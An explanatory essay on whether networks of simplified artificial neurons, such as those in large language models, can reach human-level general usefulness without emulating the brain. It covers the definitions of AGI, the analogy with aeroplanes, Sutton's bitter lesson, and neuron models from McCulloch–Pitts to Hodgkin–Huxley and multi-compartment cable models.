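# Can networks of simplified neurons reach human-level general usefulness without modelling the brain?

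## What is being asked: artificial neurons, brain emulation and general usefulness

An artificial neural network is a computer program that links very many small formulas, each a crudely simplified version of a nerve cell. Large language models (LLMs), which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, are networks of this kind, and nobody copied them from a brain. Researchers in whole brain emulation want to map a real nervous system and then run a computer model that works internally the way the original does. Some AI researchers have long expected that enough simple units, with enough training, will produce AI as broadly useful as a person. Others think these units leave out something essential, and that engineers will eventually have to model the brain itself in detail.

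### Neurons, real and artificial

A biological neuron receives signals through its branches, the dendrites, and sends them out along a fibre, the axon. The contact points between neurons are called synapses. *Bio-Inspired Adaptive Neurons for Dynamic Weighting in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes how a neuron usually fires. Sodium ions flow into the cell and change its voltage, and if the voltage reaches a threshold, the cell produces a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike travels down the axon to the synapses, where it releases chemicals that bind to the next cell's dendrites and cause an electrical response. Below the threshold the cell doesn't spike, but several weak inputs that arrive close together can add up to reach it. A neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 7,000 synapses on average, according to *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology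 and Diseases*. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, puts the number of neurons in the whole human brain at 61 to 99 billion, so the familiar figure of 86 billion is uncertain.

The artificial neuron, or unit, keeps very little of this. Its formula is

*y* = *f*(**w** · **x** + *b*)

Here **x** is a list of inputs and **w** is a list of weights, one for each input, which represent synapses. The dot means that the unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the products. The bias *b* shifts the result up or down, and *f* is a simple nonlinear function. A common choice for *f* leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

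Suppose an artificial neuron receives three inputs, 2, 1 and 3, with weights 0.5, −1 and 0.2 and a bias of 0.1. The sum is 1.0 − 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, and because it is positive, it is also the output. If the middle input rises from 1 to 2, the sum falls to −0.3 and the output is zero. Kriegeskorte and Golan (2019), in *Neural network models and deep learning*, describe the sum as a comparison of the inputs with the weights, since for a given overall strength of input it is largest when the two patterns match.

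The formula approximates a neuron in a statistical sense. A real cell emits separate spikes at particular moments, whereas the unit outputs one number, which modellers can read as a firing rate in spikes per second. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (Tyulmankov, 2024) treats *f* as shorthand for the whole biophysical process that turns input current into a firing rate. *Neural network models* (2023) also treats the rate as a probability density of firing, so at 40 spikes per second, the chance of a spike in any given millisecond is about 4%.

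Averaging discards the timing of spikes, so the formula treats a cell that fires 40 evenly spaced spikes in a second the same as one that fires them in a few tight bursts. It also treats the cell as a single point, which leaves out any calculation the dendrites carry out on their own. The link to firing rates is looser in an LLM than in neuroscience, because nobody fits an LLM's units to recordings from living cells. But Tyulmankov notes that every neuron model omits something, including models that track calcium and individual receptors. How much detail a modeller should keep depends on what the model is for.

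### From single units to language models

Engineers arrange units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Without the nonlinear function, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. A network's abilities depend on its weights, which start out as random numbers.

Training adjusts the weights and biases, usually by gradient descent. Suppose the right answer in the example above was 1.0 instead of 0.7. The squared error is then 0.09, and calculus gives the rate at which that error changes with each weight. For the first weight the rate is 2 × (0.7 − 1.0) × 2 = −1.2, so raising the weight lowers the error. With a step size of 0.01, the weight moves from 0.5 to 0.512. Adjusting the other two weights and the bias in the same way brings the output to 0.79. Training repeats this an enormous number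 of times over small batches of examples. In a network with many layers, backpropagation computes the rates for all the weights together by working backwards from the error at the output.

An LLM gets its weights in two broad stages, neither of which requires measuring a brain. In pre-training, the network goes through very large amounts of text and predicts each piece from what came before. The error measures how little probability it gave to the piece that actually followed. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve tasks, largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempt, and the weights shift to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a leading model of 2026, credits it to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which refers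 to efforts to make a model behave as its developers intend.

### Simulation and emulation

People who want to start from the brain distinguish simulation from emulation. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines a simulation as a model that gives the same outputs as the target system for the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever goes on inside it. An emulation also matches the outputs, but does so by running the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of biological detail.

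The distinction between simulating and emulating a brain comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which borrowed the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator imitates one machine's low-level functions on another. In Sandberg and Bostrom's mathematical version, *s*(*t*) is the state of the brain at time *t*, and a rule *R* takes that state and the current input to the next state, *s*(*t*+1). A model with its own states and rule simulates the brain if its outputs stay within some tolerance of the brain's. It emulates the brain if its rule is the same as *R*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Since brains are noisy and probably chaotic, no model would track one exactly for long, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

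Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model can learn to reproduce the author's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up. An emulation of the author's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the author's brain.

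This is a strong argument about copying a person, but it has less bearing on useful AI. A general-purpose LLM learns from the writing of a vast number of people and does not have to reproduce any one of them, so lacking a childhood is not a defect in it. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect the diary model to fail in unfamiliar situations, because it has learned the patterns in the text but not the causes behind them. That concern does apply to LLMs, and researchers can test it by giving them problems unlike anything in their training.

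### How much detail to copy

Many options lie between imitating only behaviour and copying every molecule. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels. The table groups them and adds a row at the top for systems that copy only behaviour.

| What the model copies | What is inside it | Sandberg and Bostrom's level |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | Anything that gives the right outputs | Not on their list |
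| Algorithms and large-scale organisation | High-level functions, or brain regions as linked modules | 1–2 |
| Average activity | Units whose outputs stand for firing rates | 3 |
| Spiking and wiring | Simplified neurons that produce spikes, wired according to a connectome (a map of which neurons connect to which) | 4 |
| Electrical detail | Ion channels, currents and voltages in separate compartments of each cell | 5 |
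| Cell chemistry | Metabolites, neurotransmitters, proteins and gene activity | 6–7 |
| Molecules | Protein complexes, single molecules and finally quantum effects | 8–11 |

A project can borrow an algorithm from the brain and ignore most of how brain cells work. For example, *Creating Intelligence* (Overmann, 2026) builds a computing scheme on two ideas from neuroscience without modelling cells in detail. The first is that a group of neurons represents information by which few of them are active, and the second is that memory retrieves things by their content.

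LLMs don't fit neatly into the table, because their units resemble those at level 3 but their wiring is designed by engineers rather than copied from a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues avoid this problem by rating models on seven separate dimensions, including connectivity, cell types, timing and plasticity (the way connections change with experience). An ordinary artificial network rates at or near the bottom on most of them, because it has artificial connections and a single type of neuron, and doesn't really model time.

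Models further down the table need more computing power and far more measurement, while those further up need more understanding, since whoever writes a model of a brain region as a module has to know what that region computes. Training a network can avoid the need for that understanding, because the designer supplies data and a measure of error, and gradient descent finds a function the designer didn't have to specify.

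A brain modeller can leave out the finer details only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that there is some level below which the details stop mattering. Computers have it, because their logic operations follow their own rules and one can predict them without tracking every electric current. Turbulent fluids lack it, because small eddies feed into large ones and no coarse model suffices. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most of the experts placed the level needed for brain emulation between 4 and 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that elements of levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first. Eighteen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the question as central and unresolved. All these experts were estimating what it takes to reproduce a brain, but a machine that does useful work might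 need much less, or might need something that brains do not have.

### Three definitions of AGI

"As useful as a person" also needs defining. AI of that breadth is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but people use the term for quite different things.

OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The criterion is how well a system performs work, and the definition isn't restricted to desk work.

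*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles and games, defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, and learn it as efficiently. This definition gives little weight to what the system already knows.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) start from the psychology of intelligence testing. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They split this into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Their website still showed only those two models in August 2026. They exclude physical skills and say they are measuring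 human-level AI, not economic value.

Some hypothetical systems would meet one of these definitions and fail another. A system that did most paid work superbly, but needed a thousand times more practice than a person to learn a new card game, would meet OpenAI's definition and fail ARC Prize's. A system that learned anything as fast as a bright child, but had so far learned very little, would meet ARC Prize's and fail OpenAI's. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system could score 90% overall and still have no long-term memory storage, which would severely limit it in practice.

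Definitions of AGI also disagree about existing systems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the claim that these systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definition it considered, only those based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on ability profiles or learning efficiency did not, and the economic ones gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts don't cover GPT-6 and are less durable than the finding that the definitions disagree.

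That mismatch had practical consequences in September 2026, when Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said after the release of GPT-6 Astra that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. Astra had scored close to the maximum on ARC Prize's latest benchmark in one of two test set-ups, but ARC Prize had cautioned against reading such a score as proof of AGI.

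### Usefulness as a functional standard

General usefulness is the ability to do most of the tasks people value as well as a human would, whatever happens inside the system. Someone who needs a contract checked or a program repaired cares whether the work is good, how much supervision it took and what it cost. If the definition also required a system to work like a brain, it would settle the question in advance, because networks of simplified neurons would fail by definition.

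Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, similarly judge intelligence by breadth across domains and depth within them. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports their argument that the human brain is only one form of cognitive architecture and that a general intelligence need not share it. Chen and colleagues conclude that current LLMs already qualify. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that success on benchmarks does not by itself entail general intelligence. The objection also applies to usefulness, because a benchmark samples a few tasks under controlled conditions and a job contains many others.

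The inside of a system still matters under a functional standard, because if a missing mechanism keeps an AI from learning on the job, its work will suffer. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers compensate for poor long-term memory by feeding a model ever longer stretches of text at once, so that it can look things up again each time. They regard this as a contortion that hides a weakness, and they doubt that it can work for tasks that build up context over days or weeks. Under a functional standard, the workaround is a good solution for as long as it works. Whether it can handle those longer tasks therefore matters more to usefulness than whether it resembles memory in a brain.

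### Three claims in one

The statement that networks of simple units are enough for general usefulness combines three claims. Each depends on the one before it, so a later claim can be false when the earlier ones are true, but it can't be true if an earlier one is false.

The most basic requirement is that some setting of the weights, in a network small enough to build, produces the behaviour of a generally useful worker. If no such setting exists, no amount of training will help, and richer model neurons become an obvious thing to try.

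The next claim is about learning: training must be able to find a suitable setting, if one exists, with data and computing power that people can actually obtain. The history of the field shows that a suitable setting can exist well before training can find it. Kriegeskorte and Golan recount that networks with several layers were already popular in the 1980s and theorists understood their advantages, but the method fell short in practice, mainly for lack of computing power and data. If training failed to find a suitable setting, we would need better learning methods, which might come from neuroscience or elsewhere.

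The last is about timing, because training has to reach general usefulness before returns diminish too far. Each new model might cost more and improve less, until progress reached a plateau well short of that goal. One version of this prediction placed the plateau before GPT-6. GPT-6 Astra is now out, so that version can be compared with what happened.

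## The case that intelligence can be built without copying the brain

Long before language models existed, people expected to build intelligent machines without copying the brain, and they had an argument for it. In outline it runs:

1. Usefulness depends on what a system does, whatever happens inside it.
2. Very different mechanisms can do the same thing.
3. What makes a brain useful is far simpler to reproduce than the biology behind it.
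4. Engineers can find a mechanism that reproduces it, from a theory of intelligence or by trial and error.
5. So engineers can build a generally useful AI without copying the brain.

The first premise only restates the functional standard for usefulness. The others are claims about the world, and the later ones are less certain. Even if they all hold, the conclusion gives no reason to prefer networks of simple units over other designs. Classical AI researchers relied on much the same argument when they wrote programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules, and those programs stayed far from general usefulness.

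### One function, many mechanisms

Multiple realisability is the idea that different mechanisms can do the same thing. Philosophers mostly debate it as a claim about minds. *Does neural computation feel like something?* describes computational functionalism, the view that a mental state, even a conscious one, is defined by the role it plays, regardless of the material it runs on. Usefulness requires only the much weaker claim that different mechanisms can produce the same results. Someone who rejects functionalism about pain can still accept that a calculator and an accountant get the same total.

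Recovery from brain damage provides some evidence that intelligence can be built without copying the brain. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (Muehlhauser, 2014), an interview with the neuroscientist who proposed that term in 2000, Koene pointed out that after some kinds of brain damage, and some retraining, another part of the brain takes over the lost function. He added that this doesn't work for every function. The replacement is also still brain tissue, so the example shows that a function can move, but not that a quite different mechanism could perform it.

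The cochlear implant is a better example. In a healthy inner ear, sound vibrates a membrane, with high notes at one end and low notes at the other, and hair cells turn the vibration into nerve signals. An implant bypasses the membrane and hair cells without simulating either. Its processor splits the sound from a microphone into frequency bands and sends pulses to a row of electrodes, each of which stimulates the nerve fibres for one range of pitch.

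Robin Hanson, an economist who writes about brain emulation, used this example in a post called *Signal Processors Decouple*, when about 200,000 people had artificial ears. He argues that only a tiny fraction of an organ's physical properties carry the signal, so a replacement needs to reproduce only those. He expects that someone with one artificial ear and one real one could tell them apart, but the artificial one still serves most of the same practical purposes. Hanson thinks the brain works similarly, because people can do most of what a job requires even after moderate doses of drugs that interfere with the chemicals neurons use to communicate.

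But the ear is an easy case. Engineers knew what it was for and could describe its input and output in terms of pitch and loudness. The implant also relies on an intact brain, which learns to interpret its crude signal. Nobody can describe the input and output of a whole brain in this way, so the implant proves the general principle but doesn't show that it extends to intelligence.

### Simple algorithms or simple cells?

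Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argues that it does extend that far. Byrnes's *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* begins with how hard it is to explain even small circuits. Crabs and lobsters have a cluster of about thirty neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, that produces the rhythms of the stomach. Researchers have its wiring diagram and have studied it for decades, and they still can't fully explain how it works. (Byrnes took this account from a history of neuroscience and did not check its references.)

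A second example comes from electronics, where Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution in 1996 to produce a working circuit of just 37 logic gates on a reprogrammable chip. The circuit worked in ways that no engineer would have chosen. Some transistors didn't act as on-off switches, parts of the circuit seemed to affect each other electromagnetically, and the same design ran differently on supposedly identical chips. Neurons have many more side effects for evolution to exploit, so Byrnes expects much of the brain's inner workings to remain impossible to understand in practice.

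But a complicated circuit can do something simple. The ganglion produces a rhythm, and Byrnes could program a rhythm in one line of code. Byrnes argues more generally that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and why it helps, and then write software that does the same. A circuit helps an animal only by exploiting regularities in the animal's world, Byrnes reasons, so those regularities should explain why it helps.

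Byrnes is most confident about the neocortex, the large outer part of the brain associated with thought. Byrnes thinks it runs roughly one learning procedure throughout, which finds patterns, builds a predictive model and uses it to choose rewarding actions. Byrnes is less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, which drive instincts. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499, with no simple reason behind it. On this reasoning, human intelligence should be easier to work out than a microscopic worm with 100 neurons. Engineers know which human abilities they want, such as conversation and invention, but any quirk of a worm's neuron could be an accident or could save the worm's life once every five generations.

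In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, Hanson favours emulating the brain instead. He argues that ordinary AI needs a substitute for nearly everything useful that a whole brain does, while emulation needs a substitute only for what a cell does for the brain: take in signals, change its internal state and send signals out. A model of a cell can ignore how the cell reproduces or defends itself. Emulation also needs scans and computers, but the simpler the cells turn out to be, the less it needs of either. Sandberg and Bostrom's emulation roadmap, from the Future of Humanity Institute, relies on the same idea in a section headed "Little need for whole‐system understanding".

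A brain can't be simpler than the cells in it, but Hanson grants that a *substitute* for a brain could be simpler than a good substitute for a cell. That would require evolution to have built something basically simple out of intricate parts and never managed to simplify them. Hanson doubts this, because people do a very wide range of tasks, and even if a simple system could do each one, doing them all might take a complex system. Also, where researchers have successfully modelled brain tissue, mainly in the early stages of sight and hearing, what the cells contribute has looked simple.

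Much of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "simple". The procedure for training an LLM can be described in a few pages, while the trained network is huge and nobody can read its weights as an explanation of how it works. So Hanson had reason to expect the finished system to be complex, and Byrnes had reason to think that people wouldn't have to design that complexity by hand. Byrnes seems to have been wrong to expect readable code for each useful thing a brain does, since for much of what LLMs do, engineers have only the training procedure and the results.

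Hanson also wrote that successful AI systems had managed only a small range of human tasks, which is no longer true. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) argue that AI needs more neuroscience, but they acknowledge that language models pass professional exams, write and debug code, and solve open problems in mathematics.

Emulation's narrower goal also brings less obvious difficulties. The modeller must measure the right properties of each cell, and researchers still disagree about how much computing a single neuron does. Koene used to stress that good scans and models of the components would be enough, but has since given more weight to understanding the brain. To tell whether an artificial hippocampus works, a modeller has to know how a real one behaves. Someone training an LLM to write software can check its work more easily, by running the software to see whether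 it works properly.

### What aeroplanes show

The best-known argument for ignoring the brain is that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. *When Planes Fly Better than Birds* (2025) describes how engineers achieved flight without copying the form of the bird, and asks whether intelligence can be achieved without copying the brain. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* applies the comparison to LLMs, which can finish a sentence as a person would although their architecture differs from the brain's. The technology company Galois makes a similar point in *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"*, that the first car engineers probably didn't spend much time on the physiology of horses.

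Only animals could fly until engineers built machines that fly by a different mechanism. This refutes any general rule that engineers must copy nature's only working example, but it doesn't show that intelligence is like flight.

In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), Zador, Escola and 25 colleagues, including the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, reject the analogy with flight. They note that the pioneers of aviation did study birds. More importantly, they argue that aeronautical engineers have a different kind of goal from AI researchers. Planes beat birds on speed, range and cargo, but they don't need to fly through a dense forest and land gently on a branch. An engineer who wanted a plane to do that would study birds closely, and AI researchers do want to match human intelligence.

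Whether this reply succeeds depends on which human abilities count. Checking a contract is more like carrying cargo, since the client doesn't care how the checker thinks. Cooking in a stranger's kitchen is more like landing on the branch, because the kitchen is as unpredictable as the world animals evolved in. OpenAI's definition of AGI also includes physical jobs, so a system that could only do work like checking contracts might not meet it.

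*Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience*, an essay from the GPT-3 era, makes a different objection. Aeronautical engineers could stop copying birds because they had physics and, eventually, aerodynamics, which applies to birds and planes alike. The essay argues that no such theory exists for intelligence, and compares present knowledge to physics before Galileo and Newton. It concludes that AI researchers have left biology behind too early, because they lack a "neurodynamics" to play the role of aerodynamics.

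The history of flight doesn't fit this objection very well. Engineers write the lift on a wing as

*L* = ½ *ρ* *v*² *S* *C*

where *ρ* is the density of the air, *v* the speed, *S* the wing's area and *C* a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. Doubling the speed therefore gives four times the lift. But the formula doesn't predict *C*, and in 1901 the Wright brothers, whose gliders had lifted less than published tables predicted, built a small wind tunnel and measured it for dozens of wing shapes. They flew in 1903. Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski worked out the mathematical theory that explains lift by the circulation of air around the wing between 1902 and 1906, and the Wrights didn't use it. They had Newton's mechanics, a rough formula and a good way to compare one wing with another.

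AI researchers use similar formulas, called scaling laws, to predict a model's error from its size, its data and the computation used to train it. Like *C*, the constants in these formulas come from measurement. The comparison is imperfect because an aircraft builder needs lift itself, whereas lower error in predicting text is only a proxy for useful work. With a theory of intelligence, researchers might be able to predict which abilities appear at which level of error, but for now they mostly have to train the model and test it.

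### Trial and error in place of a theory

Evolution shows that trial and error can produce intelligence without any theory, since it produced ours, but it also suggests that the process may take a great deal of time or computation. Zador and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the abilities all animals share rest on more than 500 million years of evolution. They added that animals are born with most of the skills they need or pick them up quickly, so training a network from random weights has to supply what animals inherit from evolution as well as what a child learns.

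Training has advantages over evolution. A mutated animal provides very little information about each gene, since it either leaves descendants or doesn't. Backpropagation calculates a separate correction for every weight in a billion-weight network, with roughly as much computation as running the network a few times. Engineers can also choose directly what to train for, while evolution selected for survival and kept brains small enough to carry. An LLM learns from text that intelligent people have already written, so it doesn't have to rediscover everything.

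Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers keep underestimating general methods that make use of computation, which 70 years of research have shown to be "ultimately the most effective". Researchers usually work as if the available computing power were fixed, which would make building in their own knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and a general method that can use more of it eventually overtakes the handcrafted one. In Sutton's example of chess, the methods that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of most researchers in the field, who had tried to use human understanding of the game.

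Chess suits Sutton's lesson unusually well because its rules are exact and a computer can tell who has won. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, DeLong (2025) reprints Sutton's essay and agrees that computing power and general methods keep winning, but asks which range of problems this holds for.

The lesson also allows for borrowing from neuroscience. Sutton objects to building in human knowledge of a particular problem, which a general learning method taken from the brain would not do. Zador and colleagues (2026) stress that reinforcement learning, attention and several other advances introduced new computational ideas rather than scaling up existing ones. That is compatible with Sutton's history, because more computing power helps only if someone has found a method that can use it. But researchers can find such a method without a theory of intelligence, by trying many designs and keeping those that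 score better, much as the Wrights did with wings.

*Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* called it a fool's errand to seek human-level intelligence through benchmarks, trial and error and ever more data. That approach has since produced systems that solve open mathematical problems, even though we still lack a theory of intelligence. Trial and error has therefore substituted for theory across a far wider range of problems than the essay allowed. It works best where attempts are quick and a computer can score them. A model can attempt a million programming exercises overnight, but a robot learning to make omelettes has to use real eggs or practise in a simulation that may model them inaccurately. A theory or an idea from biology could help most in work like this, where every mistake wastes time and materials.

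### Searle's molecule and Koene's chip

The philosopher John Searle suggested, in a remark that Galois quotes without giving its source, that treating the neuron as the brain's basic functional unit might be like treating the molecule as the basic functional unit of a car. Someone could know where every molecule in an engine is and still not know what a piston is for.

Searle (1998), in *How to study consciousness scientifically*, allows that neurons and synapses may be the wrong units for explaining consciousness. Searle (2000), in *Consciousness*, lists alternatives that other researchers had proposed, from maps and clouds of neurons down to microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. Neither point is about how well a system performs. Communications of the ACM quotes a proponent of a theory that consciousness depends on the physical hardware, so behaviour can't settle whether a machine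 is conscious. Even this proponent holds that intelligence is about behaviour.

If Searle was right about neurons, that would be a problem for people who want to copy a brain neuron by neuron, since they might copy the wrong things. An LLM's units only have to produce useful results. His doubt would matter for usefulness if something below or above the level of the neuron did work that no practical number of simple units could match, and finding out whether it does requires measurement.

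In an interview with Muehlhauser, Koene uses a computer chip to discuss how much anyone can learn from watching a system. He proposes selecting a piece of the brain and treating it like an unknown component on a chip. The investigator decides which signals matter (for the chip, the 1s and 0s but not the heat it gives off), then works out how the component turns inputs into outputs. Koene's model for this is Ted Berger's work on an artificial hippocampus, which uses a Volterra expansion. This formula adds up the separate effects of past inputs, then adds corrections for the joint effects of pairs, triples and so on.

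The same comparison also supports an objection. Suppose the investigator can only watch the chip run a few programs. A component with ten inputs, each 0 or 1, can receive 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. If it has one output and the investigator has seen 1,000 of the patterns, 24 remain, and 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, different functions fit the observations. A component with memory is even harder to work out. LLMs have the same problem as the diary model, because human writing is only a limited sample of what human minds can do.

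Communications of the ACM reports that researchers applied standard neuroscience methods to a processor whose structure and function they already knew. The results were "surprisingly similar to the results found about real brains", but fell well short of a satisfying understanding of the processor. Michael Lewicki, an expert on neural processing, agreed with the general point but replied that one group's failure doesn't mean a whole field would fail after decades of developing specialised tools.

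Both versions of the chip problem are a bigger problem for emulation than for LLMs. An emulator has to identify which of the functions that fit the data a particular brain computes. Someone who only wants a chip that runs the same software can design a different one. Similarly, a network only needs a function that does well on the tasks people care about. If it fails on unfamiliar problems, its developers may be able to fix that with better data or training.

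### Borrowing from the brain and modelling it

Zador and colleagues make the best-known case for relying on neuroscience in their 2022 white paper. They credit neuroscience with inspiring convolutional networks and reinforcement learning. Convolutional networks, which process images in stages, go back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of vision in cats, and reinforcement learning drew on studies of animal behaviour. The team thinks neuroscience can also drive the next advances, and proposes an "embodied Turing test" to measure progress. An artificial beaver, for example, would pass if its behaviour, including its dam-building, was indistinguishable from a real beaver's.

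They chose animals because they regard abstract thought as a recent addition to much older skills of perception and movement. They argue that matching those older skills would be most of the work of building general AI, and that the remaining step to human-level intelligence would be considerably smaller. In fact, AI made its great advances in language and mathematics first, while physical skills lagged behind. This counts against the idea that abstract skills must be built on animal ones, but it supports the white paper's warning about how hard physical skills are. In 2026 Zador and colleagues wrote that no existing system could yet make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen.

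The 2026 paper names three gaps that scaling alone is unlikely to close: physical interaction, learning that continues after training, and efficiency in energy and data. But it accepts that scaling may well continue to produce gains, and doesn't predict whether the current approach will plateau in three years or fifteen.

Artificial networks use far more energy than the brain, but this need not stop them from being useful. A brain runs on about 20 watts. In a comment under the essay on brain-inspired AGI, Byrnes estimates that a computer could use 10,000 times as much power before its electricity cost as much as a minimum-wage worker. That would be 200 kilowatts, or $14 an hour at seven cents per kilowatt-hour. Such a machine could do office work from a data centre, though it couldn't run on a robot's battery.

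Advocates of neuroscience argue that the brain is a useful source of ideas, which is a much weaker claim than that engineers must model it. The weaker claim is hard to deny, although people disagree about how much AI has taken from the brain. The 2022 paper describes attention, a central mechanism in LLMs, as "loosely inspired" by the brain, while the 2026 paper counts it among the insights that engineers took from specific findings in neuroscience.

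AI's past borrowing from neuroscience is only modest evidence that its next advances will need neuroscience. Zador and colleagues say that the findings AI draws on are often decades old, so AI has made a great deal of progress with little help from recent neuroscience. They believe this is a missed opportunity, but it may instead be a sign that engineers can manage without recent neuroscience.

Hardly any of these researchers claim that a useful AI must contain a detailed model of the brain. The white paper aims to "abstract the underlying principles", and includes working out which biological details AI can ignore in its greatest challenge. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) look to the brain for design principles such as sparse spikes and changeable connections, and describe a shift towards defining AGI by core cognitive skills instead of perfect human emulation. Feather, Khosla and colleagues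 (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, do want a model's internal activity to match a brain's, but as a standard for models of biological intelligence. They note that the brain is the only example of intelligence that everybody accepts, though not necessarily its upper limit.

To show that engineers must model the brain, someone would need to find a valuable task at which networks of simple units kept failing, whatever the training, data or architecture. They would then need to show that adding biological detail solved the task and that a simpler idea borrowed from the same biology did not.

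## What an artificial neuron leaves out of a real one

If networks of simple units kept failing at some valuable task, the simplicity of the units would be an obvious possible cause. Real neurons do much that the formula *y* = *f*(**w** · **x** + *b*) leaves out. Neuroscientists have a series of models that include progressively more of this behaviour. They have also tried to measure the gap by finding how large an artificial network must be to imitate a detailed model of one neuron.

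### From one formula to thousands of equations

The artificial neuron descends from a model that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. In its usual modern form it is

*y* = 1 if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … ≥ *θ*, and otherwise *y* = 0

Each input *x* is 1 if active and 0 if silent, and *θ* is the threshold. *Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?* (Jones and Kording, 2020) notes that such a neuron can act as a logic gate. With two inputs whose weights are both 1, a threshold of 2 gives AND and a threshold of 1 gives OR. Today's units usually have a graded output instead of an all-or-nothing one, but the output of either version depends only on its present inputs, not on earlier ones.

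The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron adds time and spikes. Its equation is

*τ* d*V*/d*t* = −*V* + *R* *I*

where *V* is the cell's voltage above its resting level, *I* the incoming current and *R* the resistance of the cell's membrane. The time constant *τ* sets how slowly the voltage leaks away. When *V* reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets the voltage.

The doctoral thesis *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) used a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, in which each excitatory input raises the voltage by 2 millivolts. Suppose the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest. Ten simultaneous inputs add up to 20 millivolts, so the cell spikes. If the same inputs arrive 5 milliseconds apart, some of the voltage leaks away between them, so it peaks at about 8 millivolts and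 the cell does not spike. Simulations of a whole fly brain have used neurons this simple.

A spike in the integrate-and-fire model is only a rule that the modeller adds. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who worked on the giant nerve fibre of the squid, showed how spikes arise from ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through the membrane. Their main equation is

*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *I*(sodium) − *I*(potassium) − *I*(leak)

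where *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The sodium current is

*I*(sodium) = *g* *m*³ *h* (*V* − *E*)

Here *g* is the conductance with every sodium channel open, and *E* is the voltage at which the sodium current would stop. The variables *m* and *h* run from 0 to 1 and describe gates in the channels. If *m* is 0.5 and *h* is 0.6, then 0.5³ × 0.6, or 7.5%, of the channels are open. If *m* rises to 0.9, 44% are open. Each gate follows its own equation, whose rates depend on the voltage. A rise in voltage increases *m*, which lets in sodium and raises the voltage further. This runaway process produces the spike. The spike ends because *h* falls and potassium channels open, both more slowly than *m* rises.

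The Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe a single spot. Multi-compartment models add the branches by dividing the cell into hundreds of short segments, each with its own voltage:

*C* d*V*ⱼ/d*t* = (currents through segment *j*'s own channels and synapses) + Σ *g*ⱼₖ(*V*ₖ − *V*ⱼ)

The sum runs over the neighbouring segments *k*, and *g*ⱼₖ is how easily current flows between segments *j* and *k*. The equation is based on Wilfrid Rall's theory, which treats dendrites as leaky electrical cables. An input far out on a branch reaches the cell body later and weaker than one nearby (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025, *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*).

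Branches also change how fast a neuron responds. If a steady current flows into a point neuron without active channels, the voltage gets 63% of the way to its final value in one time constant. In a very long cable, it gets about 84% of the way in that time, because current also spreads along the cable (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025, *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*).

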